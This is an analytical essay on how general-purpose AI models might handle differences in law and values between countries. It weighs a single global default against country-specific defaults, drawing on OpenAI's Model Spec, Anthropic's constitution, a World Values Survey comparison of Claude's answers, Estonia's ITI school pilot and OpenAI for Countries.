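# Global defaults, country-specific defaults or user choice: how AI models can respond to differences between countries

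## What has to be decided when one model serves many countries

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions for people in many countries. Those people live under different laws and disagree about religion, family, sex and politics, so a model's developer has to decide whether it should answer all of them alike. The developer can give everyone one default, vary the default by country, follow each country's law, or let users adjust the model within fixed limits. A country can also build its own model, though few have the means to build one at the frontier. Companies already face this choice. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum, and reports that governments want systems they can help build as well as translations.

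When a user asks "How should I care for my ageing mother?", no fact settles the answer, because customs differ over who should look after her and how. "What rights do gay people have here?" has a factual, mostly legal answer, but some states restrict what anyone may say on the subject. Russia bans what its law calls propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations, and since December 2022 the ban has covered audiences of every age. Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 makes promoting homosexuality a crime. Prosecutors and judges decide whether a factual summary of the law counts as propaganda or promotion, so a company cannot be sure in advance that such an answer is legal.

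### What a default is

A default is how the model answers when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for anything different. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls defaults "overridable starting points", the model's best guess at what somebody wants.

Suppose a user types only the question about her mother. The model could start with how brothers and sisters might share caring for her mother at home, or with how to get a professional assessment and compare care homes. Either opening implies a view about who is responsible for the care. Listing the arrangements without stating a preference still involves choosing their order and what to leave out. Asking the user what her family expects is often a good reply, but it is also a default that the developer has to choose for everybody.

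OpenAI accepts that a clever enough model could work out the right answer by itself in fields such as mathematics, where success has an objective test, but not where people disagree about what a good answer is, because intelligence alone does not settle which trade-offs to make. That seems right for the mother at least. A better model will have more information about dementia and the price of home care, but that won't settle whether a daughter ought to give up her job. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, describe a similar case, in which a hospital assistant helps a family decide how much risk an ageing parent should take. The family does not see the model's default and can do little to change it. If that default is closest to the values of one population, as they argue, families in every country where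 the model is used will get the same default.

Some defaults are easier to change than others. In OpenAI's scheme, hints in the conversation can change tone and style, but truthfulness and objectivity change only when somebody explicitly asks. No user or business can override the hard rules that rank above both. A guess about where somebody lives is only a hint, so by the logic of the scheme it may change how an answer sounds but not the facts in it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, sets the same limit on localization (adapting a shared model to a country's language, curriculum, law or customs). In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, localization may override only the weakest class of rules, except where legal compliance requires more. That text dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026)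 record a revision on August 18, 2026, but don't mention localization among the changes they list.

### Where behaviour can vary

A developer can make a model's answers differ between countries at several layers. The deepest is the training data, the text from which the model first learns. If that text contains far more about American care homes than about Egyptian households, the model will be more useful to Americans. The developer can add Egyptian sources, but this changes the model for users in every country.

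The next stage is post-training, in which answers are rated by people or according to written rules, and further training makes the better ones more likely. A developer could post-train a separate version for each country, but would have to gather data and run tests for each. Dao-Sy and colleagues point out that the countries furthest from a model's default generally have the least data and computing power to do this. Training one version that adapts its answers to the user's country, when that is known, is cheaper.

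That information usually arrives in the system prompt, the instructions that the developer or deploying business places before the conversation, which users mostly can't see. A line in the system prompt can name a country or tell the model to follow a national syllabus, and it can change from one session to the next. An output filter is a separate program that checks the finished answer and can block or trim it, so the model may write a full account of gay rights that never reaches the person who asked. Users can also influence answers through settings such as custom instructions and through the memory that some products keep of earlier conversations.

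These layers are hard to tell apart from the outside. If an answer about gay rights leaves out marriage, the training data may have contained little about it, post-training may have taught the model to avoid the topic, or a hidden instruction or a filter may have removed it. A legal-omission notice, which tells the user that something is missing for legal reasons and what kind of thing it was, addresses part of this problem. OpenAI promises to include such a notice, with the reason for the removal, in each affected response in its consumer products. But a notice can only cover what someone removed on purpose, not gaps in the training data that nobody has noticed.

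### Guessing where the user is

A model needs some indication of which country is relevant before it can adapt. OpenAI says an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation and can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction. Four clues are common, and each is unreliable for a different reason.

The network address shows roughly where a connection joins the internet, so an Egyptian on holiday in Amsterdam looks like a Dutch user. A virtual private network (VPN) relays traffic through another country, so its user appears to be there. The networks of international companies can have the same effect by accident.

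Account details, such as a billing address or telephone number, do not change when a user travels, so they still indicate a holidaymaker's home country. They can be misleading for a migrant, who may have moved from Poland to Norway ten years ago and still pay with a Polish card.

Language is the weakest clue to a user's country. Spanish is an official language in about twenty countries and Arabic in more than twenty, and the laws of these countries differ greatly. Turkish speakers live in Berlin, and many people write to a model in English because they expect better answers.

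A user's own statement is the best evidence of which country they are in, but it can be misread. Someone who says "I'm from Lebanon" may live elsewhere now. A product's memory can keep a statement long after it stops being true, and a student who mentions Brazil may only be writing an essay about it.

Even with perfect information about a user, a model would still have to choose which country to go by, because the relevant country depends on the question. For example, a nurse from Manila might work in Dubai while her mother still lives in the Philippines. When she asks about her mother, the relevant care services are in Manila and the relevant customs are her family's, so her network address is misleading. When she asks what rights gay people have "here", she presumably means Dubai, so her network address is the best clue and her Philippine bank card is misleading. Choosing the wrong country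 could get somebody arrested if the question is about the law, whereas in the mother's case it would lead to clumsy advice.

VPNs make this worse, since people in countries that restrict speech have the most reason to use them. A user in such a country who appears to be in Sweden will avoid any local censorship of the answer, but may also get a confident description of Swedish law rather than their own. The model can reduce this danger by saying which country it has assumed, or by asking the user. Asking works well as long as users lose nothing by answering truthfully, but once a developer withholds answers by country, some users have a reason to name the wrong one.

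### How far countries disagree

The World Values Survey has asked people in different countries the same questions since 1981. The Policy Institute at King's, in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, counts over 450,000 respondents in 120 countries. The seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022, is the most recent with results from many countries. The eighth began in January 2024, and diaNEOsis' *World Values Survey* (2026) presented the Greek results in April 2026, with those from other participating countries still to come.

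People in different countries disagree about whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. According to the World Values Survey (2023), 81.5% of respondents in Egypt in 2018 agreed strongly that they do and another 16.3% agreed, while in China that year 62% agreed strongly and 36.2% agreed. In the Netherlands in 2022, only 2.1% agreed strongly and 9.8% agreed, while 54.3% disagreed or disagreed strongly (World Values Survey, 2024). These percentages are not weighted to match each country's population, so the decimals are unreliable, but weighting would hardly close a gap this large.

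The pattern does not follow continents neatly. *Family policy from a global perspective* (2025), in the *International Journal of Population Studies*, reports strong agreement across Africa and much of Asia, but places Japan among the countries with the most disagreement, along with Germany and the United States. It suggests that the growth of public elderly care may have changed what Japanese city families expect of one another. If so, part of what looks like a difference in values is a response to available services, and a model with information about the help available near the mother can partly adapt its answer before anyone decides how it should handle differences in values.

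Respondents to the World Values Survey also rate whether homosexuality can be justified, from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always"). In Jordan in 2018, 89.5% chose 1 and 0.2% chose 10. In Andorra that same year, 6.1% chose 1 and 52.9% chose 10.

Many publics are split between these poles. In the World Values Survey, 17.1% of respondents in the United States chose 1 in 2017 and 16.6% chose 5. In Singapore in 2019 and 2020, 46.3% chose 1 and 17.1% chose 5. How divided a country looks also depends on how the answers are grouped. Equaldex's *Justifiability of homosexuality*, a compilation of results for 88 places, treats answers from 1 to 3 as "not justifiable" and from 8 to 10 as "justifiable". In Vietnam, this puts 23% of respondents in the first group, 24% in the second and more than half in neither. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) counts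 answers from 1 to 4 as disapproval, so it includes people who answered 4, whom Equaldex leaves out of both groups.

A developer who wanted to base national defaults on such figures would have to decide how to handle Singapore. It could side with the largest single group, which is less than half of respondents, or choose a midpoint that about one respondent in six chose. Dao-Sy and colleagues note that values within a country vary with age and social position. Values also change over time. diaNEOsis found that about nine in ten Greeks call democracy a good way of governing, down seven points from 2017. Among people aged 18 to 35, the figure is around 83%.

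The figures also don't help with the question about gay rights, because the user asked about the law and the figures measure whether people think homosexuality is justifiable. In 2022, Singapore's parliament repealed the country's ban on sex between men, and a user there needs to know that regardless of what her neighbours think.

### Five options, two questions

If a developer or a country applied each option on its own, the answers would look roughly like this:

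| Option | "How should I care for my ageing mother?" | "What rights do gay people have here?" |
|---|---|---|
| One default | Asks about her health and wishes, then sets out care at home, moving in together and residential care, in the same manner everywhere | States the law of the user's country, with the same completeness and tone everywhere |
| Country-specific default | Starts from prevailing custom: sharing care among the children in Egypt, arranging professional help in the Netherlands | States the local law, in a tone or with a framing that suits prevailing opinion |
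| Deference to local law | Changes little, because few laws restrict advice about family care | Shortens or withholds the answer where the law requires it, with or without a legal-omission notice |
| Bounded customization | Follows the user's settings, such as a wish for religious guidance, but never helps anyone to neglect or defraud her | Lets the user choose length, tone or a religious perspective, but never misstates the law |
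| National model | Reflects the customs and services that the country's own institutions chose to build in | Depends on who controls the model: a full account in one country, silence in another |

A model with one global default can still give different answers in different countries. The laws of Andorra and Jordan differ, so honest answers about them must differ too. The model applies the same standard everywhere for how much it tells the user and how it treats the side it does not take. The dispute over country-specific defaults is therefore mainly about framing and about questions like the mother's, where the model has no local fact to report and only local opinion to go by.

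Developers can combine these options, as OpenAI does. Its policy allows localization to change language or tone, but not the substance or balance of facts. OpenAI may still leave out content that the law requires it to omit, as long as a notice discloses the omission. A national model could also combine options by letting the country's citizens customize it within limits. Any combination needs an order of precedence because its parts will sometimes conflict. For example, a user may have asked for complete answers in a country whose law forbids one, and the developer then has to decide whether the model follows the user's setting or the law.

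Where a company stores its data is a separate decision from how its model answers in each country, although people often use the phrase "sovereign AI" for both. A company can keep every French conversation on servers in France and still answer exactly as it does in Canada, or keep all its records in one American data centre and answer differently in Paris and Montreal. Storage location affects which courts and police can most easily demand the records, and someone who asks about gay rights in a country hostile to gay people may care more about that than about the wording of the reply.

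## The case for one default everywhere

A single default protects people who disagree with the majority in their country. Even in Jordan, about one in ten respondents to the World Values Survey did not say that homosexuality is never justifiable. Under a default based on the national figure, that tenth would get answers in a tone chosen for everyone else, and people who ask what rights gay people have are probably more likely than most to be in that minority. Under a single default, a lesbian in Amman and a lesbian in Andorra get equally complete answers in the same tone, which differ only in the law they describe.

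The daughter asking about her ageing mother is in a similar position. Nearly all Egyptian respondents agreed that adult children owe their parents long-term care, but she may be one of the few who don't, or she may agree and be unable to provide it. If the model starts with how she and her siblings could share the work because her network address is Egyptian, it may be taking a side in a family argument. A single default also makes wrong guesses about location less harmful. A nurse whose VPN places her in Sweden may still get the wrong country's law, but she won't also get advice based on Swedish attitudes to family.

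Outsiders can check one standard more easily than a hundred. OpenAI argues that a published target helps people tell whether a surprising answer is intended or a mistake, and that written rules force the company to make any change openly. With a single default, outsiders can also test a model by asking it the same question from twenty countries and looking for differences that local facts don't explain. If the developer deliberately varies the default by country, a difference could be a fault or a policy, and testers need to know every country's policy to tell which.

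But a published standard only describes how a model is supposed to behave. OpenAI has released a set of scenarios, called Model Spec Evals, that test how well its models follow its Model Spec, and it reports broad improvement over time. However, OpenAI is evaluating its own models, and a high score would only show that a model follows the rules, not that the rules are fair to people in Cairo.

A single default also makes it harder for governments to get a model's answers changed. If a company maintains an Egyptian version of its model, with its own guidance on how to discuss homosexuality, then somebody already looks after that guidance and the company has accepted that Egyptians should get something different. A ministry that wants a paragraph removed is asking for one more edit. Without an Egyptian version, the ministry has to ask the company to create one or to change the answer for the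 whole world, and the company can refuse by pointing to what it does everywhere else. This obstacle is real but small, because a country-specific filter is not hard to build and a government can threaten to fine the company or block its product. OpenAI's limits on localization already make an exception for legal compliance.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's version of the single default is a rule called "Assume an objective point of view". Under the company's 2025 wording, the model was to describe the significant views on a disputed question fairly, give more weight to better-supported ones, and say plainly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. It could be sensitive to local norms but was to apply the same principles in every place and language.

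*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, lists this as a user-level rule in the February 2025 version. The user level is the second lowest of the Model Spec's five levels of authority, below root, system and developer and above guideline. Setting aside a user-level rule still takes an explicit request, because OpenAI thinks such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

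System messages come from OpenAI and outrank user-level rules, so the company could in principle slant ChatGPT in one country without telling anybody. It has promised never to use them to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products. The promise does not cover businesses that build on its models. In 2025 OpenAI encouraged those businesses to follow the same principles but did not require it, so a broadcaster or a ministry could give its own chatbot a point of view, subject to OpenAI's usage policies. "One default everywhere" therefore describes ChatGPT better than it describes other products that run on OpenAI's models.

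OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, reorganizing it around five values, as described in its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. The objectivity rule seems to have survived in substance. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style but kept objectivity among its firmer criteria. Users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they want to hear. thezvi's review, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

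To illustrate the rule, the document adds an example in which a user who once told the model "I'm a committed Democrat" asks about a United States Supreme Court decision. The good answer gives both supporters' and critics' arguments, while the bad one complains about the court's conservative majority. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives OpenAI's reason, which is that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization. The same reasoning seems to apply to countries, since somebody who says "I'm from Egypt" has not asked for the majority Egyptian view of the family.

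Other parts of the revision could favour local variation. Infobae reports that OpenAI wants its models to adapt the manner of their answers to the user's language and culture, and that it has added a principle about following relevant social norms. In Amman, those norms may include not discussing homosexuality at all, and a model that followed them could hardly give a complete account of gay rights.

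Thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The Supreme Court example is easy because everyone knows who the two sides are. For the mother's question, the model first has to decide which views are significant, and that depends on whose views it counts. An answer balanced for the Netherlands would treat the duty to care for parents as a minority opinion, while one balanced for Egypt would barely mention the alternative. A single answer for both countries has to be balanced for some reference population, and the word "objective" doesn't specify which one.

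Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, relies more on the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which sets out the company's intentions for the model, generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules. It describes good values as "genuine care and ethical motivation" combined with practical wisdom, not as a fixed set of correct values. Under the constitution, Claude should be even-handed on contested political and moral questions. It should give balanced information, use neutral words rather than loaded ones, make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and generally keep its opinions on matters such as abortion to itself, as most professionals who deal with the public do. It should not give up factual accuracy for the sake of balance.

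Relying on judgment makes the auditing argument weaker for Claude than for ChatGPT. Askell and colleagues concede that this reliance makes Claude somewhat less predictable, less transparent and harder to evaluate. They also wrote the constitution mainly for Claude, whereas OpenAI says that its Model Spec is mainly for humans. An outsider can check whether Claude used a loaded word much more easily than whether it showed practical wisdom.

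### Testing Claude against 90 countries

A model can treat every user alike and still favour the values of some countries. In *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, the independent researcher Pourdavood (2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, does so. He compared its answers to 55 questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey with data from 90 countries. He chose questions on which countries disagree, covering moral permissibility, gender and family, religion, tolerance, political authority and economics.

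Pourdavood asked each question in two formats. In the direct format, he gave the model the survey's wording and asked it to pick the option that best represented its view, without explaining. He repeated every question five times and got at least one usable answer to 52 of the 55. In the advice format, he turned each question into a personal dilemma. For example, the item on homosexuality became a message from a parent whose 19-year-old son has just come out as gay. The writer's own parents want the son told that this is wrong, but the writer's wife wants to support him.

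The direct answers followed a northern European and English-speaking pattern. Pourdavood measured the correlation between Claude's answers and each country's averages, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern and 0 no relation:

| Country | Correlation with Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|
| Germany | 0.861 |
| Netherlands | 0.846 |
| New Zealand | 0.844 |
| United States (14th) | 0.769 |
| Pakistan | 0.289 |
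| Libya | 0.284 |

The margins of error for Germany and the United States overlap, so the American rank of 14th is uncertain, but the gap between Germany and Libya is far too large to be chance. A second method, which compared whole distributions of answers instead of averages, ranked the countries in almost the same order. The size of the correlations is less informative than the ranking because some items have two answer options and others eleven. Unless Pourdavood rescaled the answers first, that difference alone would raise every country's correlation.

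Pourdavood claims that Claude often holds positions that no human population holds. Claude's answers fell outside the range of all 90 national averages on 31 of the 47 items with enough repeated answers. It chose 10 out of 10 when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, while the highest national average was 9.02. It chose 4 out of 4, the strongest disagreement, when asked whether men make better political leaders, while the highest national average was 3.69.

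This comparison exaggerates the result because it sets one respondent against national averages. An average mixes people who answer 1 with people who answer 10, so anyone who picks the end of a scale is likely to fall outside the range of averages. More than half of Andorran respondents also chose 10 on homosexuality. The problem is worst for items with two options. On whether people would object to drug addicts as neighbours, the averages run from 1.01 to 1.64 on a scale from 1 to 2, so either answer, given consistently, would have put Claude outside the range. Pourdavood acknowledges that the ends of the scales may inflate the effect. When he combined items into an index of tolerance and personal autonomy that survey researchers commonly use, Claude scored 1.881 and Denmark, the most liberal country in the data, scored 1.869. Claude still leans clearly liberal on this index, but only about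 as much as Denmark.

The advice format is closer to how people use Claude. Pourdavood posed each dilemma once without a location and once for each of 12 countries, adding "I'm writing to you from" and the country's name. The countries ranged from Sweden and the United States to Bangladesh, Nigeria and Egypt. A second copy of Claude Sonnet 4 read all 715 answers, classified each answer's style and placed the stance behind it on the survey's scale.

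Naming a country hardly changed Claude's stance. The average shift was 0.108 standard deviations, when researchers conventionally call even 0.2 small, and no single country's shift was statistically significant. In three out of four comparisons, the stance was the same as when no location was given. When it did change, it moved towards the named country's values 60% of the time, so naming the country had some effect. Pourdavood concludes that Claude adjusts its framing and keeps its substance, but the framing didn't change much either, since the mix of styles was largely the same for Egypt and Sweden.

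About 61% of the answers presented several perspectives and leaned towards one, and another 30% gave a clear recommendation. Only about 5% gave competing views equal weight, and fewer deferred to the user's culture or values. Claude was most direct on gender and family, where 80% of answers gave a clear recommendation, compared with 9% on economic questions.

The survey instruction doesn't seem to have made Claude invent opinions. When Pourdavood removed it, refusals rose from 14.9% to 44.4%, but on the 33 questions that Claude answered both times, the answers were nearly identical. Without the instruction, then, Claude often declines to give a view, which is roughly what an even-handed model should do. The advice answers show that users who never ask for an opinion can still get answers with this lean. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from October 2025, gave almost the same direct answers.

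The study has other limits besides its choice of divisive questions. Both models are older than the constitution of January 2026, and Pourdavood matched his questions to principles that Anthropic described in 2022, so his results are weak evidence about the current document. He tested no other company's models and cannot separate the effects of the constitution and the training data. He worded each dilemma only one way and gave the location in a single sentence. Earlier researchers did shift GPT models' answers for most countries by telling the models to answer as somebody from a named country. The model that wrote the answers also judged them. A human coder closely agreed with its judgments on a sample of 40, but Pourdavood says that the coder and the model share a Western perspective. He is the only author, but he has published his code and prompts, so others can repeat the work on newer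 models at little cost.

His study also illustrates the auditing argument. Working alone and without institutional support, he could measure the lean of a product used around the world because there was only one Claude to test. If Anthropic had made ninety local versions, he would have had to test each of them.

### Whether a default has to match public opinion

Defenders of a single default can accept most of these findings and still argue that a default needs reasons, which survey averages do not provide. On whether it is justifiable for parents to beat their children, the averages ranged from 1.23 to 6.01 on a ten-point scale, and Claude chose 1. Few people would want the model to move to 4 because that is nearer the middle. Pourdavood says extreme answers should be expected from principles such as choosing the least discriminatory response, because a model following them goes as far as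 it can in one direction. He does not argue that Claude should endorse harmful practices, and he accepts that someone who believes in universal principles would see the uniformity as a strength.

Matching an average wouldn't make a model neutral either. Few people in Jordan or Andorra hold the average of the two countries' views, and an average weighted by population would give China far more influence than the Netherlands. Every default favours somebody's values, but on this view a developer can still be fair by applying the same standard to everyone and publishing its reasons. The standard doesn't have to please everybody. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that Joanne Jang, who worked on model behaviour at OpenAI, said in 2025 that no single set of standards could.

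I think that is a good reply on questions about beating children, military coups and women's right to lead. It is much weaker on the question about the mother.

There is no widely accepted principle for deciding whether a daughter should give up her job to care for a parent, or how equal incomes should be. Good reasons for a standard on violence don't justify applying it to these subjects. Yet Claude also leaned one way in most of its economic answers. A defender of one default needs to either justify each such lean separately or have the model lean less where there isn't a good justification.

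The reply also assumes that the developer's reasons are good, and most of the people judging them work at the company. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 people around the world largely agreed with its Model Spec, but people who broadly agree with a document can still disagree sharply about how a model applies it to somebody's family.

Finally, the same advice can have different consequences in different places. A father in Stockholm who openly supports his gay son risks an argument with the grandparents. In Nigeria, where sex between men is a crime, the same openness could expose the son to arrest. A single default can handle this, since it allows local facts to change the answer, but the model has to take those facts into account. Pourdavood's results don't show whether Claude did, because the judge recorded only the stance and style of each answer. An answer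 that supported the son and warned about Nigerian law could have received the same score as one that supported him without the warning.

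## The case for defaults that differ by country

A company that gives every country the same default still has to base it on somebody's values. In Pourdavood's study, Claude's answers were close to the German averages and far from Pakistan's, so a user in Lahore already gets a default that fits Germany better than Pakistan. Supporters of country-specific defaults argue that if a model has to start from somebody's values, Pakistanis have a better claim than a company in San Francisco to choose the starting point for Pakistan.

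Countries already run their other institutions differently from one another. The Estonian state decides what history pupils in Tallinn learn, and hardly anyone thinks it wrongs them by teaching more about Estonia than about Texas. An assistant that a ministry gives to every pupil is more like a textbook than a foreign newspaper. Ivo Visak heads the AI Leap Foundation, which runs Estonia's programme for AI in schools. In GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, he argues that if Estonians don't steer AI themselves, the market and private companies will.

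OpenAI is wary of having that much influence. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if the company's models obeyed only instructions that fitted its view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The passage is about instructions, but the worry applies at least as much to defaults, because they reach everyone who gives no instructions.

Advice that ignores local custom is also often worse advice. A daughter in Cairo who asks how to care for her ageing mother probably has to deal with what her brothers expect and what her relatives will say if she refuses. An answer that opens by comparing care homes doesn't help her with either. Judging by the World Values Survey, starting from the assumption that family will provide the care would suit nearly everybody in Egypt but few people in the Netherlands, and most Egyptians wouldn't have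 to explain their circumstances.

The remaining argument is practical. A country that cannot build a frontier model can use a foreign one unchanged, have somebody adapt it, or use a weaker model. OpenAI, which sells adapted models, argues for adapting the best model available. It has a commercial interest in this argument, but few countries have a better alternative.

### Language, facts, customs and opinions

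These arguments support some local changes much better than others. A local version can change the model's language, the practical facts it gives, the customs it assumes and the positions it takes on contested questions.

The case is strongest for improving how well models handle a country's language. Visak says that Estonian has only about a million speakers, and his foundation works with the Estonian Language Institute to improve how ChatGPT and Gemini handle it. Nobody loses when a model writes better Estonian. The case is weaker for restricting a model to one language. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, the Estonian school app replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons. Over a quarter of Estonia's residents speak Russian as their first language, and some of their children would presumably like difficult physics explained in Russian. By requiring Estonian, the ministry is deciding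 how a minority should learn, though it may have good reasons.

Adapting practical facts to the country is nearly as easy to defend. Visak points out that students treat AI tools like diaries and mix schoolwork with personal troubles, so a model that tells a distressed 16-year-old in Tartu to call 911 instead of 112 could do real harm. Schoolwork also depends on local rules. Martin Filippov, a mathematics teacher in Tallinn, says in *Õpetaja*, from Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, that AI's solutions often don't meet the requirements of the Estonian curriculum. He now teaches his pupils how to prompt ChatGPT for solutions that do. A standard model can evidently give them local answers, but a local version would make that training unnecessary. Defenders of a single default have no reason to object, since they also want answers to reflect local facts.

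Customs are harder, because a model can either tell the user about them or assume she will follow them. If it tells the daughter that her brothers will probably expect her to take their mother in, that prediction helps her whether she wants to agree or refuse. If it starts with which room her mother should have, it assumes she will agree, which helps only if she wants to. Starting from custom is still reasonable where almost everyone shares it and the user can correct the assumption with one more sentence. It is less reasonable in the Netherlands, where about a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with the duty to care, or gave no clear answer.

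The case is weakest for positions on contested questions. People govern themselves partly by arguing about such questions and changing their minds, and an assistant that starts from today's majority view gives that view an advantage in the argument. The point about bad advice doesn't do much to justify country-specific positions either, because a user in Amman may need to know that most Jordanians disapprove of homosexuality, but the model can tell her so without disapproving of it itself. The fact that few countries can build a frontier model is a reason to give the others access to one, but it doesn't justify changing the model's opinions for them.

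### What OpenAI offers governments

OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Countries, a programme for governments, in May 2025 as part of Stargate, its project to build large data centres. It offered to help countries build their own data centres, to provide citizens with a customized ChatGPT "localized in their language and for their culture", and to raise a start-up fund with each country. Partner countries would in turn invest in Stargate. OpenAI promised to coordinate the programme with the US government and presented it as a democratic alternative to authoritarian AI. These terms qualify the argument from self-government, because a country that adapts ChatGPT under the programme does so within limits that an American company sets and in a project that the US government helps to coordinate.

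Much of the programme has little to do with how a model answers. El Destape's *OpenAI busca aumentar el uso global de la IA*, a republished Reuters report from January 2026, says that eleven countries were taking part and that each deal has a different structure. In Norway and the United Arab Emirates, OpenAI was working with other companies on data centres. In South Korea, it was exploring a warning system for floods and other water problems. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that its deal with Malta gives all citizens access to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, together with a course in AI literacy.

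The agreement with Chile in November 2026 is similar. OpenAI describes a memorandum of understanding that covers AI in public administration, training for civil servants and support for start-ups, with no commitment to invest or buy anything. Its announcement does not mention changing how the model answers Chileans. El Mostrador's *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios* (2026) reports that the first phase is free and that public bodies will pay if they later develop their own projects.

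Chilean critics have focused on data and procurement. ABC Color's *Gobierno de Kast firma acuerdo con OpenAI y genera dudas* (2026) reports that the government had not released the details of its agreement with OpenAI, and that Gael Yeomans, who leads the opposition party Frente Amplio, formally asked for the text. She objects to a joint committee that will set priorities and choose the first uses, because it would let a supplier help define what the state needs before any tender. If a government ever asked for changes to a model's answers, a committee like this might agree on them, so her objection would matter for defaults too.

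### The Estonian pilot

Estonia's school app, ITI, is the best-documented local version of ChatGPT. It runs on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for schools and universities. Students in the 10th and 11th grades got access in late January 2026. In Apolitical's example of the main difference, ordinary ChatGPT writes an essay about the Greek gods when a student requests one, while ITI asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for good tutoring, such as asking students to explain their reasoning and prompting them to catch their own mistakes. The developers continuously test the app against these criteria and adjust it when it falls short. It can also recognize warning signs in a conversation and direct the student to Estonian support services.

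None of these accounts describes ITI taking an Estonian position on a contested question. Psychologists chose its questioning style because they believe it helps people learn. The style isn't an Estonian custom and might work just as well in Brazil. The pilot shows that a small country can get a frontier model adapted to its language, services and teaching aims, but it provides little evidence about customs and none about political opinions.

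The Estonian case also shows that a country's institutions and its users can want different things. About 900 students tried the app before its release, and Apolitical describes their reaction as encouraging. Visak, in *Ivo Visak: enne pärisaru ja siis tehisaru*, gives less favourable figures for the first school year. About 12,500 students opened accounts, between 4,000 and 5,700 used the app each month in the spring, and students rated it 3.07 out of 5 on average. They complained most often that it asked too many questions. OpenAI (2026) said in May that ChatGPT Edu "reaches" over 20,000 Estonian students, which must include many who had never opened an account.

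By November, about 3,200 students were using ITI each week, roughly one in six of those with a licence, according to ERR's *€2 million tender seeks developer of schools AI learning platform*. Students said they preferred standard ChatGPT because it answered faster. A school may reasonably give pupils something they like less if they learn more from it, but nobody knows yet whether pupils learn more from ITI. A trial led by the University of Tartu, with more than 9,000 students, should produce its first substantial findings at the end of 2026. A ministry would need a different reason to override the preferences of an adult who asks about her mother, because she has not enrolled in a course.

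The foundation's agreement with OpenAI ends in February 2027, and it has opened a tender worth up to €2 million for a supplier to continue the work until August 2028. This seems to support the argument from self-government, because Estonia can take its criteria to another company, as it could with a textbook, while users of a worldwide default can only hope that the developer listens to them.

### Which promises cover which versions

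In its localization post of February 2026, OpenAI relies on the "red-line principles" in its Model Spec, some of which apply to every deployment. OpenAI says it will never allow its models to enable severe harms such as violence, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out using them for targeted or large-scale exclusion or manipulation, for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic life, and it promises to protect users' privacy. These commitments cover OpenAI for Countries.

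OpenAI makes other promises only for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ordinary ChatGPT. Users of these products should have easy access to trustworthy information that is critical for safety and be able to learn the important rules behind the model's behaviour. OpenAI's limits on localization, including its protection of objectivity, also apply only to these products.

This division matters because governments are likely to buy products that don't have to follow the consumer principles. In 2025 OpenAI left those principles optional for organizations with ChatGPT subscriptions, as it did for businesses that build on its models. ChatGPT Edu appears to be such a subscription. If it is, the red lines would not have stopped an education ministry from asking for a version that presented one side of a national controversy, unless this amounted to manipulation or broke another rule.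 OpenAI responds that anyone can still use the consumer version. Estonian students do so knowing that the two versions differ, but a pupil whose school app presents a slanted history of a war may have no reason to look elsewhere.

This could matter in Jordan as well as Estonia. OpenAI says that more than a million students in Jordan have used Siraj, an AI assistant that is part of a wider government initiative. In the same account, OpenAI does not explain how Siraj handles contested subjects.

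OpenAI's competitors face the same choice. Google supplies Gemini to Estonian teachers in the same programme. Microsoft sells European governments "sovereign" cloud services, which mainly concern where data is kept and who can access it. Anthropic lets businesses that deploy Claude adjust many of its defaults within fixed limits, which could give a public broadcaster or a ministry some room for a local version. Meta has released the weights of its Llama models (the numbers a model learns in training), so a ministry can post-train its own version, and Meta has little control over the opinions that version expresses. A government that dislikes OpenAI's red lines could therefore turn to an open model, though it might be less capable.

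### The ChatGPT for the Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its localization post, the news site Semafor reported on a project that tests the approach. According to Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, OpenAI was working with G42, an Emirati AI conglomerate, on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. Because retraining the model would cost too much, OpenAI would fine-tune the existing one through post-training.

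OpenAI officials told Semafor that the fine-tuned version was for the UAE's government. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said that it would accommodate the local language, political outlook and restrictions on speech. Only one unnamed person, who had worked on the project, said that the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This doesn't show that OpenAI agreed to build such a chatbot. The details were still undecided at the time, and Semafor reported only that the final version "may come with content restrictions".

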